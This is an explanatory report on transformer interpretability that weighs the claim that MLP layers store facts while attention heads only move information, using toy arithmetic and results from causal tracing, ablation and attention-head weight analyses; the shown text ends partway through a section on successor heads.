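# Do MLPs store facts while attention only moves information? Objections, evidence and tests

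## How attention and MLP layers work, and what the two descriptions claim

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into short units called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward layer. The attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. These models can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so their weights, the numbers learned in training, must somehow link France to Paris. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case (France, capital, Paris).

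A common description of where these links are stored is that MLP weights hold the facts and attention only moves information from one token position to another. This report calls it the separate-roles account. It grew out of two papers that studied different things, and it claims more than either of them did. Explaining how much more requires some of the arithmetic inside a layer.

### The residual stream

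At every token position the model carries a running vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This is the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, a vector from a lookup table. Each attention layer and each MLP layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. To "read" from the stream means to multiply it by a weight matrix, and to "write" means to add a vector to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax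 turns the scores into probabilities. (The formulas here leave out bias terms and normalisation, as much of this literature does.)

A toy model makes the rest easier to follow. Its text has two tokens, "France" and "capital", its stream has four numbers, and its only possible next tokens are "Paris" and "London". The four numbers have these invented meanings:

- the token here is "France"
- "France" came earlier in the text
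- the token here is "capital"
- the next token is "Paris" (if positive) or "London" (if negative)

The stream at "France" starts as (2, 0, 0, 0) and the stream at "capital" as (0, 0, 1, 0). In a real model, such meanings may not exist, and if they do, they need not correspond to single coordinates.

### One attention head

A head computes its output for one position from the streams at that position and at earlier ones. Its weights do two separate things. The QK part, built from the query and key weights, sets where the head reads. It produces a score for each available position from the vector here and the vector there, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The OV matrix, the product of the value and output weights, sets what the head writes for a position it reads. Writing x_j for the stream at position j and a_ij for the attention weight from position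 i to position j, the output at position i is

head(i) = Σ_j a_ij · (x_j W_OV), summed over positions j up to i.

Elhage and colleagues show that a head's attention weights and its OV matrix can be studied separately. If we record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in the next, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. The OV matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, but it passes through a bottleneck of often 64 or 128 dimensions, so the head cannot pass on most of what is in the source vector.

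In the toy model, suppose the QK part at "capital" gives "France" a score of 1.1 and "capital" a score of 0. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose also that the OV matrix sends the first coordinate to the second and discards everything else. Then the head reads (2, 0, 0, 0) at "France", transforms it into (0, 2, 0, 0), and writes 0.75 times that, (0, 1.5, 0, 0), at "capital". The stream there becomes (0, 1.5, 1, 0). The result is a transformed copy, in which "the token here is France" has become "France came earlier".

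If we change one entry of the OV matrix so that it sends the first coordinate to the fourth, the head writes (0, 0, 0, 1.5), which means "the next token is Paris", and the model gets the answer right without an MLP. The head's weights would then store the link between France and Paris. Such a head would also promote "Paris" after "France cheese", unless its QK part attended to "France" only where the next token should be a capital city. So an attention head can in principle store facts, but whether trained heads do is an empirical question.

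### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The MLP layer works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It consists of neurons, and each neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(x·k_i) v_i.

The dot product x·k_i measures how well the stream matches the key. The function f is a non-linearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Applying f to the dot product gives the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value vector the layer adds to the stream. When a neuron is read this way, as a key that detects a pattern and a value that the layer adds in response, it is called a memory cell. These keys and values are unrelated to the key and value weights of attention heads, despite the shared names.

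Give the toy model two neurons and feed them the stream at "capital" after the head has written to it, (0, 1.5, 1, 0):

| Neuron | Key | Match x·k | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |

Neuron 1 responds most strongly when the current token is "capital" and "France" came earlier, and it pushes towards "Paris". Neuron 2 responds to any mention of a capital and pushes towards "London" as a default guess. The layer adds the sum of their outputs, (0, 0, 0, 3), and "Paris" gets the highest score. Real layers sum far more terms. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined a model with 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 65,536 in total.

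Many recent models use a modified version of this formula. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models analysed in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) have gated neurons, which read the stream with two vectors instead of one. The activation is f(x·g_i) times (x·k_i), where g_i is the extra gate vector and f is usually a smooth relative of ReLU. This product can be strongly negative. If x·g_i is 2 and x·k_i is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its value vector. A gated version of neuron 1 could therefore promote "Paris" in one text and suppress it in another, which makes "memory" a less fitting description. One can still write the layer as a weighted sum of value vectors, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) does by treating the whole activation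 as the key.

### Reading a vector as words

The unembedding matrix normally acts only on the final stream, but a researcher can multiply any other vector of the same length by it, such as a neuron's value vector, a head's output or the stream after a middle layer. This is called vocabulary projection, and it gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its best-known form, the logit lens, projects the stream after each layer. In the toy model, the score of "Paris" is the vector's fourth coordinate, and the score of "London" is the negative of that coordinate. The value vector of neuron 1 alone gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "London" a score of −1. The final stream gives them 3 and −3, which the softmax turns into a probability above 99% for "Paris".

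The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, an assumption Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains that direct projection can be unreliable at intermediate layers, because those layers may use different subspaces from the final layer. A variant called the tuned lens trains a separate correction for each layer to reduce the problem. Even a faithful projection shows only what is in a vector. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these tools to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never show up as a top-ranked token. In gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron pushes down the tokens at the top of its value vector's list.

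Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can split a token's final score into a share for each component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this direct logit attribution. In the toy model, "Paris" receives 3 points, with 4 from neuron 1, −1 from neuron 2 and none from the head. Yet the model cannot answer without the head. Direct shares leave out everything a component does by changing the input of a later one. Researchers measure these indirect effects by intervening on the model while it runs.

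### Three ways to interfere

Ablation removes the output of a component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures what changes. Ablating the head in the toy model leaves the stream at "capital" at (0, 0, 1, 0). Both neurons then have an activation of 1, their effects cancel, and the model gives "Paris" and "London" 50% each. Ablating the MLP gives the same result. The two ablations do equal damage even though the toy model stores its one fact in neuron 1 and nothing in the head, including its I-shaped wiring, is specific to Paris.

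The head only delivers the information that "France" came earlier, which neuron 1 needs in order to respond. No weight in the head points towards "Paris".

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and measures the effect on the output. When the toy model reads "Spain capital", for which it has no fact, the head writes nothing and the probability of "Paris" is 50%. Replacing the head's output with its output from the "France" run raises that probability above 99%. Replacing the MLP's output instead has the same effect.

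Causal tracing is a form of activation patching designed to study factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model on a factual prompt, then run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject. They then repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation from the first run. An activation's score is the probability of the right object with that activation restored, minus the probability of that object in the noisy run with nothing restored.

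### Where the two descriptions come from

The description of MLPs as memories comes from Geva and colleagues. They compared the MLP formula with that of a neural memory, an older design that compares an input with a set of keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. The two formulas differ only in the non-linearity. The neural memory uses a softmax, so its weights add up to 1, while the MLP does not normalise its weights. Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2019) with the same observation. Their own contribution was to ask what the memory cells of a trained model contain, where a cell is a key and its value. They conjectured that the key captures a pattern in the preceding text and the value represents the tokens likely to follow. This idea is broader than a store of facts, because a cell that detects a common phrase and predicts its last word counts as a memory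 even though it holds no fact triple.

The other half of the claim comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, an omission they called a major weakness, so their paper doesn't compare attention and MLPs as places to keep facts. They also use "moving" broadly. Many of the heads they examined copied tokens, but others carried associations. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one learned pattern raises the probability of "nes", as in Knesset. Without MLPs, attention had to carry any association between distant tokens, so the example shows that heads can do this but is little evidence of what they do when MLPs are available.

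Meng and colleagues combined the two ideas. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. In the toy model attention comes first, but both orders fit the separate-roles account. The combined account has since become standard. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that attention heads manage the routing of information and that MLPs are "often conceptualized" as key-value memories. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) goes further and concludes from its results that attention heads convey information about a sequence to MLPs, "where memories are stored".

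### Three claims of different strength

Under the one slogan sit three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the algebraic form of an MLP resembles a key-value memory. This is true of the plain MLP formula for any weights, including the random ones before training, so no experiment could overturn it, and it is little evidence that MLPs store facts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the same formula to study how models do arithmetic, so the form fits a layer that calculates as well as one that looks things up. The form also doesn't distinguish MLPs from attention. Meng and colleagues note that any linear map can serve as a key-value store, and an OV matrix is a linear map, though a low-rank one.

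A stronger claim is that MLPs hold most of the facts in a trained model. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on constructing MLPs that store facts, comes close to this claim when it cites earlier probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are "a locus" of factual storage. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists both this claim and the rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge. MLPs could hold most of the facts simply because they have more weights. In a standard layer whose stream has d numbers, attention has 4d² weights and the MLP has 8d², so MLPs would hold two thirds of the facts if facts were spread evenly over those weights.

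The strongest claim is that MLPs store all the facts and attention stores none. This is the literal reading of the separate-roles account, and no weaker version justifies the word "only" in "attention only moves information".

All sides accept that only attention can combine information from different token positions. An MLP processes one position at a time, so it cannot combine "France" with a later "capital" until an attention head has brought information about both to the same position. For this reason, the MLP-based model that *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) built for comparison with attention-only models still needed one attention head. Attention would therefore take part in recall under every account, so observing that it does is not evidence that attention stores anything.

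An objection to one of the three claims does not necessarily affect the other two. Gated neurons are harder to compare to a memory, but the facts may still be in MLP weights. If models spread each fact over many neurons in overlapping directions (called superposition), it is a mistake to treat single neurons as memory cells, but the MLP layers together could still hold every fact. Meng and colleagues already treat a whole MLP matrix as the memory, rather than its separate neurons. A single trained head whose OV matrix turns a subject into its object would refute the claim that attention holds no facts, but MLPs could still hold most facts.

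## The case that MLPs store facts and attention moves information

Several kinds of evidence support the separate-roles account. In some experiments, single MLP neurons responded to recognisable patterns and promoted recognisable words. Interventions on a model while it recalls a fact suggest that MLPs supply information about the subject and attention moves it to the position where the model predicts the answer. Other work shows that some attention heads copy tokens without storing anything about them. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter open model GPT-J, which are both small and old by current standards.

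### What makes a neuron respond

If an MLP neuron is a memory cell, its key should detect some pattern in the text. To test this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, and picked 160 neurons at random, 10 from each layer. They fed the model every beginning of every sentence in its training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and recorded the 25 that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

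The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the texts fit a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One neuron in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", whether they were about pressing a button or about newspapers. Topic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, where a neuron in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows with no obvious shared wording. Deleting words from the texts showed a similar difference between layers. Removing the last word changed the activation more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers.

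This is good evidence that the neurons respond to something people can recognise, but weaker evidence that single neurons are the right units to study. The residual stream is similar for similar texts, so the 25 texts that best match a random direction might also have something in common. Geva and colleagues argued that three matching texts would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but they did not compare the neurons with random directions.

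### What a neuron promotes

The second half of a memory cell is its value vector. Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find the token that each value vector promotes most, then compared it with the token that followed the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words. Keys and values in the upper layers are therefore linked, but more than 96% of neurons there still failed this strict test.

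Geva and colleagues got better results with the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token. They checked each vector against the 50 texts that activated its neuron most. For 46 vectors, at least one text continued with the promoted token. One neuron promoted "part" and responded to texts such as "owing in large", and another promoted "jail" and responded to "sentenced to twenty days in". These are common phrases rather than facts about a subject, and none of the examples in the paper is a fact triple.

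A layer's output also usually combines many neurons. On 4,000 texts from outside the training data, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active at once. In at least 68% of the texts, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. For example, if one neuron adds 3 points to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome", and another adds 3 to "Milan" and 2 to "Rome", then "Rome" has the highest total although neither neuron ranks it first. When the layer's top token did match that of one of its neurons, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. A layer may still act as a memory, but these results are evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in a single neuron.

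Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked beyond the top token in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They sampled value vectors from the same 16-layer model and from a 12-layer GPT-2. For each vector, students read the 30 tokens it promoted most and marked any pattern that at least four of those tokens shared. This time the experiment included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

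| Model | Tokens that fit a pattern, real value vectors | Tokens that fit a pattern, random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| 12-layer GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted units such as "kg", "yards" and "pounds". People also found patterns in a fair share of the meaningless lists produced from random vectors, so a pattern alone doesn't show that a vector encodes a concept. But they found patterns more than twice as often in the lists from real value vectors.

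The 2022 experiments also contradicted a guess from 2020 that an MLP layer might work by lowering the score of the leading candidate for the next token. Geva and colleagues measured how much a layer's ten most influential neurons changed a token's score when the layer moved it into or out of first place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the strongest neuron raised the score by 8.5 for tokens that took first place and kept it, and by 4.0 for tokens that lost it. The average effect on the losing tokens was close to zero, so they lost first place mainly because other tokens gained more.

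If a value vector promotes the words at the top of its list, activating its neuron should make those words more likely. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose value vectors promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

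So the vocabulary projection of a value vector gives some information about what its neuron does. This goes beyond the weakest claim, that the MLP formula resembles a key-value memory, because it shows that training puts usable content in the values. It does not show that MLPs hold most facts, because a list of drinks is a category rather than a fact about a subject, and neither paper compared MLPs with attention.

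### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues made that comparison using causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The noise they added to the subject's embeddings had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they repeated each run with ten different draws of noise.

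The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The difference, reported as 18.6 percentage points, is the loss that restoring clean activations could reverse. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 points. This large effect at the subject, several words before the end of the prompt, was new. A strong effect at the end would have been unsurprising, since the model predicts the answer from that position.

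To find out which layer type was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 recovered about 8 points. This matches the order of recall they proposed, with MLPs first and attention second.

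A second experiment is more informative because it tests whether the MLPs are necessary. Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the last subject token in an early layer, but kept that position's MLP outputs at their noisy values. The early restoration then lost its effect. When they kept the attention outputs at their noisy values instead, there was no similar loss. Apparently, the model can make little use of a clean representation of the subject's name until the MLPs in the middle layers have processed it.

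Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store properties of subjects, and conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact. They supported the conclusion with ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP weight matrix. The tracing result alone shows which activations the answer depends on, and identifying the weights that hold the fact takes a further argument.

There were also exceptions to the averages. The decisive token was not always the last one in the subject. For "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", and for the location of "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, MLPs again had a large effect at the last subject token, but so did attention in the first few layers. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in these models, or that the models might have to assemble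 the subject's name quickly because they have fewer layers.

A follow-up on GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), favours the second explanation. It repeated the experiment with frozen outputs and found little sign that early attention passes on the recalled fact. Where recall happens may still depend on the model family, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) located it mainly in early MLPs for GPT-based models but in attention for Qwen-based ones. The tracing results therefore support the claim that MLPs do most of the recall at the subject in GPT-style models, but not the claim that MLPs store every fact.

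### Recall in three steps

The fullest description of how the two layer types cooperate comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 prompts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the models completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". From their experiments they reconstructed three steps:

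1. Early MLP layers add many properties of the subject to the stream at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, here ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers picks out the right property of the subject and writes it at the last token.

The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from attention knockout, which sets the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives them no weight and no information passes directly between them. Several neighbouring layers were blocked at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops coming from earlier layers. Information about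 the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the subject's property does.

To study the MLPs' role, the researchers projected the residual stream at the last subject token onto the vocabulary and took the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The attributes rate was the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, before any layer had acted, the rate was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

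They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers at that position to zero. Removing early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate in GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is the most direct evidence that MLPs store facts, because the experiment removes both types of output in the same way and uses the same measure for both. But the measure is loose. "Comics" counts as an attribute of Iron Man, so a high rate shows that the stream contains words related to the subject, but not that it contains the particular fact a prompt asks for.

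The third step is harder to fit into the account. Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When an attention layer's top token was the answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th, on average, in the projection of the subject's stream. The attention layer had raised a low-ranked token to the top, which is more than simple copying.

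This could happen in two ways, with opposite implications for the separate-roles account. The stream at "Beats Music" might already contain "Apple" as one of many properties, and the OV matrix of a head might pass on properties of one kind, such as companies, while suppressing the rest. The fact would then come from the MLPs, and the head would only select it. Alternatively, the OV matrix might itself turn the direction for "Beats" into the direction for "Apple", in which case the head would store the fact.

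Geva and colleagues found some evidence that both MLPs and attention heads store facts. When they gave the attention layers the subject's residual stream from before the MLPs had added information to it, the answer appeared in attention outputs up to 50% less often. Attention therefore relies on what the earlier layers add. They also looked for facts in the heads' own weights by placing each head's OV matrix between two copies of the embedding matrix. This gives a table of how strongly the head would promote each token after reading any other token.

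When attention produced the answer, at least one head had that answer among its ten most promoted tokens for some part of the subject's name in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these links came from 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads with the most links contained hundreds of them. Geva and colleagues concluded that attention weights encode facts too, "in contrast to commonly held belief that MLPs hold such information."

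The table is an approximation because a real head reads the enriched stream, not the plain embedding of a name, so a link in the table may contribute little to the actual answer. Even so, a paper that supporters can cite as evidence that MLPs enrich the subject also contains direct evidence against the claim that attention stores nothing. Its results fit the weaker claim that MLPs hold most facts.

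### Copying with induction heads

Induction heads are the clearest example of attention moving information without storing it. They continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story introduces a character called Mira Tolvane and later mentions "Mira" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Tolvane". The name is invented, so the model cannot have learned it in training and has to get the surname from the prompt.

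The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At "Tolvane", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes into the stream that the previous token was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head's QK part gives a high score to any position whose stream contains that message. It therefore attends to "Tolvane".
3. The induction head's OV matrix passes on the identity of the token it reads, which raises the score of "Tolvane" as the next token.

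*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the second step prefix matching and the third copying. No weight in either head links "Mira" to "Tolvane". The weights contain a general procedure that works for any repeated pair, and the pair comes from the text. A fact such as (France, capital, Paris) is different because the model must be able to complete it when the answer isn't in the prompt.

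*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that this procedure needs no MLP. The model was trained to recall the label that had accompanied an item earlier in the input, using two attention layers with one head in each. The paper leaves out MLPs as neither necessary nor useful for the task. The weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies induction heads in those models by their behaviour on repeated sequences. It argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without further training.

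Later work suggests that copying is important and common. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which ablating induction heads removed most in-context learning. It also describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads do some copying.

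These experiments do not show that attention only moves information. A head that copies names from the prompt could also store learned links between tokens in the same OV matrix, and experiments on repeated sequences would not reveal them.

### How current writers state the account

Recent statements of the account tend to be more careful than the slogan. Beckmann and Queloz's (2025) philosophical paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describes the basic job of an attention head as retrieving relevant information from earlier tokens and adding it to the current one. For example, a model can interpret "bank" as a riverbank once attention has brought in information from nearby words such as "water" and "mud". This describes what heads mainly do and leaves open whether some also store facts.

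*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a fuller version, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there combines the two names into a representation of the person, and its value vectors add what the model has learned about him, such as that he plays basketball. Another head carries that information to the last token, where the model can predict "basketball".

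Beckmann's example is idealised, with one neuron for each feature, but he argues that the account does not depend on this. If features overlap in superposition, an MLP matrix can still link the direction for Michael Jordan to the direction for basketball, with the link spread over many neurons. This version is consistent with the finding that a layer's top token usually matches none of its neurons, but it is harder to check because researchers must first find the right directions.

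Beckmann points out another difficulty, which is that the same matrix multiplication can be described as retrieving stored outputs or as combining inputs into something new. To distinguish the two, he proposes dividing the largest weight into an output feature by the sum of all the weights into it, ignoring their signs. A ratio near 1 would mean that one input triggers the output, as in recall, and a ratio near 0 would mean that many inputs contribute. He reports no measurements.

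Beckmann assigns recall to MLPs in his example, but he grants in a footnote that attention heads can also recall facts through their value and output weights. He still expects most recall to happen in MLPs, partly because they have more parameters. This is the middle claim, that MLPs hold most facts. However, the number of parameters does not show what they store after training.

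## The case that attention heads store facts too

In the toy model, changing one entry of an OV matrix was enough to make an attention head store a fact. A real head would have to keep many facts in the same matrix without mixing them up. Researchers have found trained heads that seem to do this, but these heads may only be decoding what earlier MLPs have added to the residual stream.

### How one matrix can hold twenty capitals

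Give each country i a vector c_i in the residual stream and each capital a vector p_i, all of length 1. The outer product c_iᵀp_i is a matrix that links one country to one capital. Multiplying a stream vector x by it gives (x·c_i) p_i, which is the capital's vector scaled by how well x matches the country. Adding up the outer products for all countries puts the whole list into one matrix:

W_OV = Σ_i c_iᵀ p_i.

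When the head reads "France", it writes

c_France W_OV = p_Paris + Σ_i (c_France·c_i) p_i, summed over all countries except France.

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The interference would disappear if all the country vectors were at right angles to one another, because their dot products would be zero. Otherwise, the head also writes a little of the vectors for Rome, Cairo and every other capital on the list.

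Suppose there are 20 countries, the stream has 64 numbers, and all the vectors point in random directions. The dot product of two such vectors is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. A capital's score is the dot product of the head's output with that capital's vector. When the input is France, Paris scores 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √19/64, or about 0.07. Rome scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. This is the root of the sum of the squares of the chance overlap between France and Italy (0.125), the overlap between Paris and Rome (0.125) and the contribution of the other 18 pairs (0.07). The highest of the 19 wrong scores will be about 0.35 on average, well below the score of Paris. With 200 countries in the same 64 dimensions, the highest wrong score would be nearly 0.8 and the score of Paris would vary by about 0.22, so a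 wrong capital would sometimes score highest.

Training can do better than this simple sum. Twenty random vectors in 64 dimensions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so some matrix maps each country exactly to its own capital.

The real limit is the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions its output can take. Each independent outer product adds one to the rank, and the rank of an OV matrix cannot exceed the width of the head's bottleneck. GPT-2 XL divides a stream of 1,600 numbers among 25 heads, which leaves 64 dimensions for each. One of its heads can therefore send at most 64 countries to 64 independent capital vectors without error. It can get more than 64 facts right, because the right capital only needs the highest score, but some interference is then unavoidable. (Capacity theorems work out how far this can go.)

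The sum has the same form as an MLP layer, with countries as keys and capitals as values, but it lacks the non-linearity that can suppress weak matches in an MLP. Every weak match therefore adds to the OV matrix's output.

### Finding capitals in trained heads

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, searched for such matrices in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama-3.1. Their method, MAPS, needs no input text. It builds the same kind of table that Geva and colleagues used to look for facts in OV matrices, but with the unembedding matrix U in place of the second copy of the embedding matrix E:

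M = E W_OV U.

Each row of the table holds the scores for one token the head could attend to. In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, the embeddings also passed through the first MLP layer before the OV matrix was applied.

Elhelo and Geva then compiled word pairs for 20 relations. Some of the relations were about knowledge, such as country to capital or product to company, and others were about grammar, spelling or translation. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs for which the second word's entry is among the k highest in the first word's row. For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

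That threshold is low, so they checked whether similarities between embeddings alone could produce such scores. They replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

Many trained heads scored far above the threshold. In Pythia 12B, the best head for capitals ranked the correct capital among its top ten tokens for 31 of 32 countries, and 31 heads passed the threshold. If these heads store capitals, the model stores each capital many times. Results for products and companies were weaker, with a best score of 65% in GPT-2 XL and 18% in Llama-3.1 8B. The word lists were also short and included only single-token words, which favours common names, so a head that does well on famous countries may store nothing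 about obscure people.

The scores also predict what heads do when the model runs. Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". For capitals in Pythia 12B, the correlation between this measure and the score from the weights was 0.89. In the three models where they tested subjects several tokens long, the correlation was similar for most relations.

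### Removing the heads

To test whether models need these heads, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts of the form "The capital of France is" and set the heads' outputs to zero at the last position. They removed the highest-scoring heads first and stopped when accuracy reached zero or they reached a fixed limit. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads, chosen at random, in five trials.

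| Model | Score of the best head for capitals | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without these heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.97 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.97 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.49 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.87 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

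Removing so many heads might have damaged the models in general, so Elhelo and Geva also tested them on prompts about other relations as controls. These relations shared fewer than 15% of the removed heads, and the model had originally been about as accurate on them as on the relation being tested. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads for capitals barely changed the average accuracy on two control relations, from 0.89 to 0.90, so the damage was specific to capitals.

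Capitals were an unusually clear case, though. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 133 heads for official languages lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90, and removing 59 heads for products and companies lowered it from 0.67 to 0.64. Either the model has other ways to recall these facts, or it does not rely mainly on the heads whose weights contain the right links.

As in the toy model, even a fall to zero shows only that the model needs the heads, not that they store the fact. The MAPS result is stronger because Elhelo and Geva chose the heads by their weights, which link countries to capitals, before seeing what the heads do on any prompt.

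### Heads that move one step along a list

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They tested each head by sending tokens from eight ordered lists through the embedding, the first MLP, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head succeeded on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day, and it counted as a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of all the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

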